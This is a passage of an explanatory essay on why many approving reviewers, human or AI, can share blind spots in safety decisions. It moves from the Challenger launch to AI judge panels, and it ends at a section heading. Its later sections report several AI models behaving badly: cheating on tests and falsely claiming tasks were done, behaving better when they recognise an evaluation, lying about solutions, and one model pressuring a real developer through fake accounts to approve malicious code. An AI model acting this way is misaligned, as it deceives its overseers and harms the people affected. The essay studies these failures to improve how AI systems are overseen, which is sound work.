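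When the call resumed, Thiokol announced its new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone had a different view or any other comment, and nobody spoke. Thiokol then sent a signed page in which it acknowledged that the O-rings would be about 20 degrees colder than on any earlier launch and that colder O-rings take longer to seat, but didn't mention that the engineers had objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call. But the NASA managers who had heard the dispute didn't report it to the officials above them who made the final decision. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

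The commission concluded that those officials would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. They didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers were still opposed.

In this case the people who disagreed said so several times and fell silent only after their managers had decided. Anyone who joined the call for its last five minutes would have heard a unanimous panel. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers dissented therefore has to ask about the whole discussion, because the dissenters may have given up before the final vote. It also has to ask who wrote the summary that reached its senior leaders.

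The usual explanation is that managers under pressure to launch silenced their engineers and kept the dispute from their superiors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected most of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). After studying the records, she concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules and saw nothing to hide.

In Vaughan's account, the decision began years earlier. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after previous flights, analysed the damage each time and judged the risk acceptable, until they came to see a warning sign as normal. She calls this the *normalization of deviance*. In NASA's engineering culture, engineers were also expected to support their arguments with numbers, and the case against launching was weak by that standard. The worst leak had come on the coldest flight, but another flight had leaked at 75°F. The NASA managers on the call considered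 the dispute settled once Thiokol changed its recommendation, so they didn't think the rules required them to report it.

Vaughan's explanation, unlike fear alone, accounts for why experienced engineers and managers had repeatedly approved the same joint when no launch was at stake the next morning. But it doesn't fully explain the half-hour break, in which an executive asked the head of engineering to stop thinking like an engineer. Pressure and routine may both have mattered, but they call for different remedies. Protecting dissenters would help if people were afraid to speak, but it would do little if everyone sincerely thought the objection was too weak or already dealt with. In that case, the company needs a rule that overruled objections go to the final decision-makers anyway.

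We know the launch decision was wrong because the shuttle broke apart. The silence at the end of the call doesn't prove the decision was wrong, and earlier crews had come home safely after engineers accepted O-ring damage.

### Speaking up at AI companies

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company as saying that an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave few other details. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, wrote that the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job.

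In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards. Korbak says he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. Mikita Balesni says he worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, that senior leaders knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details first. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email because the company had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes.

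They worry most about the colleagues who remain, who they say are now afraid to speak. They also say that nobody knows where the limits are if conduct that was normal last month can lead to sudden dismissal. The three had an interest in presenting the firings this way, OpenAI had an interest in denying it, and neither side has published enough to settle the matter. No survey of OpenAI's staff shows whether they speak up less than before.

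But the firings may discourage objections even if OpenAI dismissed the three for reasons unconnected with their views. A colleague who can't tell what those reasons were may decide that sending the next awkward message to METR isn't worth the risk. So the letter's request for clear written rules on working with outside organisations seems sensible even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. A company can punish real leaks without discouraging objections if its staff know beforehand what counts as a leak.

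On the other side, the letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition whose title uses Wang's term for controlling the speed of AI development. This shows that many people at the company were willing to disagree publicly about its general direction. But each signer had many allies, and Asch's students gave in much less often when they had just one. The petition is weaker evidence that one reviewer would object alone to a particular model, with a launch date approaching and the reviewer's own manager in the room.

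In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at both companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

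The companies replied that they were already being more careful. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the company also uses its own models.

Mills's sources are unnamed, and she doesn't say how many of them review models or what share of staff agree with them. They described arguments inside the companies, so at least some people there were voicing their doubts. The models were unreleased, so these doubts don't contradict any approved release. Her report would matter more if one of these companies later released such a model and said that every reviewer had approved it. Outsiders could then reasonably ask whether the doubters had changed their minds, taken no part in the review, or kept quiet.

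None of these cases shows that any particular model was unsafe or that a safety review reached the wrong verdict. Silence alone would turn nine approvals into evidence against a model only if doubters hid their doubts far more often when the model was unsafe. If reviewers are right 80% of the time and nobody hides a doubt about a safe model, more than three quarters of those who doubted an unsafe one would have to keep quiet. The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic supports the more modest conclusion that an employee's silence is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if employees could object without penalty.

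### Whether outside evaluators can publish

Outside evaluators don't depend on the company for promotion, and some can disagree publicly. METR, for example, published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. Evaluators' silence is weaker evidence that they have no objections if their agreements with the company restrict what they can publish.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

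In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Korbak and his colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It didn't, but the agreed scope may turn out to be narrower than the "employee-like access" that they say its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

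An evaluator under these terms can disagree in public, which few employees can do safely. But the disagreement may still go unnoticed if the problem falls outside the agreed scope or if the evidence that makes the objection convincing is confidential. Evaluators also need the company's cooperation for their next project, which gives them some reason to soften their criticism.

Delays in publishing matter most around a release. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra only four days before the launch, so even a short delay in publishing such a report could push it past the release date. If an evaluator objects privately to the company and agrees to wait, the public will see no disagreement on launch day. Outsiders can't tell what an evaluator's silence means unless they know whether it had finished its work and was free to publish.

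## How many independent opinions a panel of AI judges provides

Companies already use AI models to grade other models' answers, and Anthropic had Claude review its August risk assessment. AI judges are easier to study than people on a review panel, who may copy a colleague or hide a doubt in ways outsiders can rarely detect. Researchers can give nine models the same thousand questions, keep each from seeing the others' answers, and count how often they are wrong on the same questions. If the models agree on a wrong answer, the reason can't be copying or fear of a boss.

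### The effective number of votes

The usual measure starts from the correlation between two judges' errors, *r*. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help to predict the other's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same questions. For a panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) derives it for AI auditors from the share of a panel that misses a fault. If each of *n* independent auditors misses a fault with probability *p*, that share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the misses of any two auditors have correlation *r*, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r, because shared misses don't average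 out. The effective number of votes is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance.

The denominator equals nr + (1 − r), which is at least nr. So the effective number of votes can't exceed 1/r, however many judges join the panel.

| Average correlation of errors | 9 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
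| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

### Nine judges and about two votes

The row for 0.39 is close to what Guneet Kohli measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026). The judges were nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes.

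| How the nine judges voted | Sentence pairs | Panel's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | 319 | 90.9% |
| At least one differed | 681 | 63.1% |
| All pairs together | 1,000 | 72.0% |

The odds that the panel was right were about 10 to 1 when it was unanimous and 1.7 to 1 when it wasn't, so agreement was a good sign. But about one in eleven of its unanimous answers was wrong, compared with the one in ten thousand expected if judges of this accuracy had been independent.

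All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. The expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. On 29 of those pairs they chose the same wrong answer, and on the other 22 they split between the two wrong answers, so a split vote doesn't guarantee that any judge is right.

In these results, accuracy tended to fall as the judges disagreed more, which counts against treating unanimity as worse than disagreement, at least when nobody is pressing the panel to agree. The trend doesn't settle whether 8–1 votes were more accurate than 9–0 votes, the comparison that matters for Dewan's argument.

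To test whether some questions are just hard for everyone, Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones at each of three levels of difficulty. The simulated judges' majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 points more than the real panel's, and shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which would miss questions that people find easy and models find hard.

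The answer key may also be wrong in places, since the majority label on a contested pair may only be the more popular reading. But the panel still had just 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

"Two votes" is a rough description, though. Two independent judges with this panel's average error rate would both be wrong on about 10.5% of pairs, while all nine judges were wrong on 5.1%. The formula matches the variance of an average, which doesn't determine the chance that every judge is wrong at once. In the earlier example of nine approvals, 2.18 votes from reviewers with a likelihood ratio of 4 would give a combined ratio of about 21, which is still a guess, but a better one than 262,144.

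A panel with a low count can still be useful. Kohli's best single judge did about as well as the panel on these pairs and beat it on two other sets of questions, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%, but finding the best judge requires an answer key. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. They came to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every one of its members.

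### More judges, and human judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three kinds of question that Kohli used. They found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli found with nine models.

The count also depends on what the panel is for. At reproducing the spread of human opinion, such as 60% for one label and 30% for another, the 32 models did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people. A measure of how varied the models' errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5. The lowest figures seem the most relevant to a safety verdict, because a reviewer who can only approve or reject has only one way to be wrong.

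Human annotators make more independent errors than the models do, but they aren't fully independent. Kohli estimated that ten people provide 5.8 effective votes on the main set of questions and 4.8 and 4.0 on the other two sets, compared with 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 for the nine models. Under the formula, these estimates imply a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between the people's errors and 0.33 to 0.39 between the models' errors.

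This comparison probably makes people look better than they are. The answer key was the annotators' own majority opinion, so a mistake most of them made would count as correct. The estimate also treats annotators as interchangeable, but reviewers at one company have often read the same documents and attended the same meetings.

### Why better models can share more mistakes

Kohli's judges came from different companies and still failed together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern across more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as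 did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who write exams include wrong options that look right. Accurate models might share mistakes only because the questions they miss have the most convincing wrong options. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with models in its group from other developers, after subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause, and the researchers leave open what is.

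Similar models also grade each other generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without an answer key, and all nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to judges marking a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same answer. A company that asks one of its models to review another should expect the reviewer to miss some of the faults the two share.

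A result from November 2026 qualifies the worry about capable models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and their errors have correlation *r*, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then 8.8% of false claims get past both. If the company replaces them with two better models that each accept 10%, with a higher error correlation of 0.5, only 5.5% get past both. The company is safer with the new pair, even though the second model now catches 45% of the first one's mistakes instead of 56%.

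Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, using probes that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but it barely reduced how often both accepted a false claim, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. So a company that picks a second judge only because it comes from another family may gain very little, especially if that judge is less accurate.

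### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers ran into this problem long before anyone used AI judges. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and a vote decides the output. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and didn't allow them to discuss it with each other. They then ran each program on a million random cases.

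Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those cases. Students who had never met made the same mistakes. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the possible orders of the points. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one problem, and that voting still had value, though it was less reliable than the theory predicted.

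Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language tried, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the required smallest circle that contains them.

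Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases and a group of three that voted failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases and the worst group on 419. A vote of three removes mistakes that only one program makes but keeps those that two or more share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 12 models and 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

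### From language tasks to safety verdicts

Labelling a pair of sentences takes seconds and has an agreed answer. Deciding whether to release a model takes longer and has no agreed answer, and without known answers nobody can calculate *r*. Even for software security, where testers can plant known flaws, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that nobody has directly measured whether models fail together when one writes the code, another defends it and a third attacks it. The figure of about two votes may therefore be too low or too high for a safety panel. AI reviewers that ran different experiments might have less correlated errors than Kohli's judges, which all read the same two sentences. But a model that behaved well only during tests could fool all the reviewers.

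Li and colleagues also tested a task a little closer to safety work, in which another panel labeled 1,000 online comments as toxic or harmless. Their measure of variety in the panel's errors was only 2.84, compared with 4.2 to 6.5 on the sentence tasks.

*JuryProbe* had three small models accept or reject factual claims, some of which the researchers had made false by changing a number or a name. Accepting a false claim is much like approving an unsafe system. All three models accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent when a number was changed, and 18.1 times as often when a name was changed. But the correlations between their errors were nearly the same, at 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names.

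The multiples probably differ so much because correlation matters more when mistakes are rare. With a correlation of 0.4, two judges who each miss half of all faults will both miss 35% of them, 1.4 times the rate expected if their misses were independent. If each judge misses only 1%, both will miss about 0.4%, which is 40 times the expected rate. Good safety reviewers also miss few faults, so shared blind spots account for nearly all their joint mistakes.

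### Which differences between judges help

The easiest ways to vary a panel barely change how many independent opinions it provides. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' answers more random, and the panel stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Asking one model several times is even worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from the same model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97, and going from one vote to five raised a small model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

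Mixing model families helps, though not reliably. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. In Kohli's panel the difference was only about 0.05, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from rival companies. Even a judge that is not a language model may make the same errors as language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by such a judge, and the median verdict of three language models repeated 82 of them. Some of these may be faults in the answer key, since four judges rejected it together.

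Choosing judges by how they behave works better. Li and colleagues started with panels of the most accurate models and replaced at most two members of each. This increased the variety of the panels' errors by 25% to 56% and slightly raised their accuracy. The strongest judges had been making many of the same errors, so it helped to replace models from the top six in accuracy with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Finding these swaps required questions with known answers, which a safety panel may not have.

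Tieman and Markou (2026) avoid that requirement in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' texts compress together than separately, which indicates shared patterns in how the models write. Pairs with less in common shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Five-model panels chosen for having less in common gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels, but their members were still far from independent.

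Adding one reviewer with a different design can sometimes catch more faults than adding many similar ones. Suppose, in the model Ghanem and Al-Bander use, that a component shared by all the AI reviewers makes them miss the same 10% of faults, and that each independently misses 20% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 28%, and a panel of them will always miss at least 10%, however large it is. One of them paired with a fully independent reviewer who also misses 28% would miss only 7.8%. But if the shared component made them all miss only 5% of faults, a large panel of similar reviewers would do slightly better than the mixed pair. And as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, reviewers with no components in common can still miss the same hard cases.

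The largest improvement came from giving the judges a trusted reference for each claim. With these references, the same three models in *JuryProbe* no longer unanimously accepted any false claim. The references were correct by design, so this result is a best case.

Ghanem expects a similar benefit from checks that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as mathematical proofs about a program. These can catch faults that every AI reviewer would overlook, but only the kinds they cover. For example, a proof that a program meets its specification won't reveal a mistake in the specification itself.

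## When all reviewers rely on the same tests and assumptions

Nine reviewers can read the evidence separately, vote in secret and answer honestly, and still all be wrong because they relied on the same misleading evidence. A proof can fail in the same way when it is based on a mistaken specification.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next, more capable agent is safe. Suppose the agents write ten papers on whether the new agent is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and each paper suggests that it isn't. If the papers were independent evidence, together they would make scheming very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and if that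 theory is wrong, their conclusions may all be wrong too.

Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20% before the papers, and each paper's result is twice as probable if the agent isn't scheming. If the ten papers are independent, they reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose that, after all the results are in, there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way and the chance of scheming is still 20%. The overall chance is then about 2%, roughly 80 times higher than if the papers were independent. Together, the ten papers are only as strong as three or four independent ones, and a hundred more based on the same theory would hardly lower the 2%.

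Bowkis and colleagues trace these shared uncertainties to agents that may have the same training, human reviewers who have biases in common, and the field's methods and concepts. Some overlaps are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others don't show up even when someone compares the papers two at a time. For example, three studies could each be wrong half the time, and any two could be wrong together a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. But if the third is wrong whenever the other two are, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected from independent studies. The effective number of votes uses only correlations between pairs, so it would count these as three independent studies.

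A shared assumption can also become false without warning. Many papers might assume that a model can't do *gradient hacking*, which means deliberately influencing its own training. If the next model learns to do it, all those papers become unreliable at once.

Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on recovering this way, because the decisive experiment would be to release a powerful model and see whether it does serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how well the results predict the model's behaviour in the world.

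### Why AI-written research may make this worse

Human scientists share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to share more of them. Ten copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so ten papers written by them may be more like ten papers by one author. AI judges' errors overlap more than those of human annotators, which fits this expectation.

Training could also make the remaining mistakes harder to find. If people reward agents for research that looks right to them, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes people notice but not the ones people miss. Human reviewers who share the same blind spots will then tend to miss the same errors, so adding more reviewers will help less than it would with human work.

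Other mistakes may be too strange for a reviewer to think of. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this. Agents can also write far more than people can read carefully. They may eventually design the measures everyone uses to judge later work, and a flaw in one measure would then affect every study that uses it. Some of their arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow.

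Bowkis and colleagues cite results on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors like these fairly easily, and impossible tasks are an extreme case. Nobody has yet directly compared hidden errors in AI and human research, so the claim that AI research will contain more of them is a prediction. Cheap research could even reduce the problem if laboratories used it to repeat important studies under different assumptions.

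### Combining evidence that overlaps

An obvious remedy is to write the dependencies down. Specialists in safety cases have proposed *Bayesian belief networks*, which are diagrams of claims and the probabilistic links between them. A company could then enter the shared theory once instead of ten times. But the diagram would leave out any links that nobody knows about, which are the dangerous ones.

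Reviewers could also rely on fewer papers. If an agent picks the most important ones, people can check those properly, but they have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent produce a handful of new studies that capture the lessons of the whole collection. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones. The better its predictions, the better the new studies summarize the collection. This would save reviewers a lot of reading, but if the whole collection rests on a false theory, an excellent summary will reproduce the false conclusions.

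They have more hope for *scalable oversight*, which means breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check. In one version, two AI systems debate and a person only has to judge the point that decides the debate. But existing methods assume the parts are easy to put back together. In a safety assessment, each part is a probability, and the probabilities depend on one another in complicated ways. Some parts will also remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree.

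The remaining approach is to train agents on problems with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to problems without known answers. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn the wrong things from them. Bowkis and colleagues regard both approaches as open problems. As a first step, they propose testing whether agents can correctly combine forecasts of events that depend on one another.

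### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

The sum for the ten papers is an instance of a general formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the risk of a catastrophe, their figure is really the risk *given that their argument is sound*. The risk that matters to everyone else has to include the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

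P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes nearly 1 in a million to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, most of it from the possibility that the report is wrong. The increase is larger in Ord and colleagues' example, where a stated risk of one in a billion becomes just over one in a million.

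A chance of 1 in 1,000 is probably generous, even for careful experts. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

They apply the formula to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis, a key part of the safety report for the RHIC collider in New York State, put the risk from a hypothetical substance called strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in its argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

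The safety argument did have a gap. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions without destroying the Earth or the stars we can see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. When they corrected the argument, they found an even lower risk, under 1 in a trillion per year, so the collider was apparently safe despite the reviewers' shared mistake.

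Lawyers have faced the same difficulty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. A number that small adds almost nothing to the formula's total, so the total depends almost entirely on how likely the physics is to be wrong and what would happen if it were.

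Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in an argument might often just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. But when the stated risk is already close to zero, it can hardly be lower, so doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up. For the same reason, the correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. A stated risk of 10% barely changes if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

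AI companies usually describe risks in words such as "low", and their arguments are much less settled than particle physics. Suppose a stated risk of 1% rests on an argument that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 20% if the argument is wrong. The total risk is then 2.9%.

How much nine approvals help depends on whether the reviewers could have found the flaw. The table continues the 1-in-a-million risk example and assumes that none of the reviewers objects.

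| Who has checked the argument | Chance that it is still flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| Nine reviewers, each of whom independently finds half of all flaws | about 1 in 500,000 | 1.02 in a million |
| The same nine, but half of all flaws follow from an assumption they share and can't see | about 1 in 2,000 | 6 in a million |

In the last row, a tenth or a hundredth reviewer with the same assumption would make no difference, but a second argument would. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for offering three arguments. It argues that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar charged black holes that would have stopped inside the Earth. If they could shed their charge, any black hole able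 to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the case in which the previous one fails, so the three together are much stronger than one argument endorsed by nine reviewers.

### Models that recognise a test

Most tests of AI models rely on the assumption that a model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is or may be being tested, can make that assumption false for every test at once. Apollo Research (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, warns that a model that can deceive and is aware of being tested may appear harmless during the test and behave differently after release.

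This kind of failure mostly helps unsafe models pass, because a safe model that recognises a test has nothing to change. Suppose safe models always pass, and an unsafe model that doesn't recognise a test fails it half the time. If no unsafe model recognised the tests, one would pass all ten about once in a thousand attempts, and ten passes would be very strong evidence of safety. If 30% of unsafe models recognise all ten tests and pass them, the likelihood ratio drops from about 1,000 to a little over 3. That is above 1, so the passes are still evidence of safety. They would be evidence against it only if safe models failed often enough for other reasons, as in the earlier example of a review that fails more often for unsafe systems.

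Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, often suspects that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meeting that standard. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

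The two figures measure different things, because the institute counted suspicions and Anthropic counted only those that seemed to affect what the model did. Neither shows that Mythos 5.2 would behave worse if it thought nobody was testing it. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of testing changes the model's behaviour. The complaint seems fair, since readers need that estimate to judge how far to discount the other test results.

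It also matters how often a model suspects a test when there isn't one. A model that suspects a test in 96% of its real work can't use that suspicion to tell tests from real use. If it behaves well whenever it is suspicious, it will behave well nearly everywhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at both how inclined models are to distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do it.

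*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives some idea of the effect on behaviour. The experiment gave Claude Fable 5.2, the version for general release, a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

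Fable 5.2 also cheated less than other models on a wider set of such temptations, in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. At first peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task with weaknesses in its grading, and lied about some of its solutions. Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If it holds up, any number of reviewers could have read the benchmark results and sincerely agreed that the new model had stopped cheating.

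Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

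Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model has said its surroundings aren't real. Dismissing every failure as the model playing along would be a mistake, as would trusting every pass.

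Newer models have behaved better in this kind of test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training has improved the models or the models have become better at noticing tests. More reviewers reading the same transcripts won't settle this, because both explanations predict the same good behaviour. A test that the model can't distinguish from real work would help, as would close observation of the model once it is in use. Such observation is also becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

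### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

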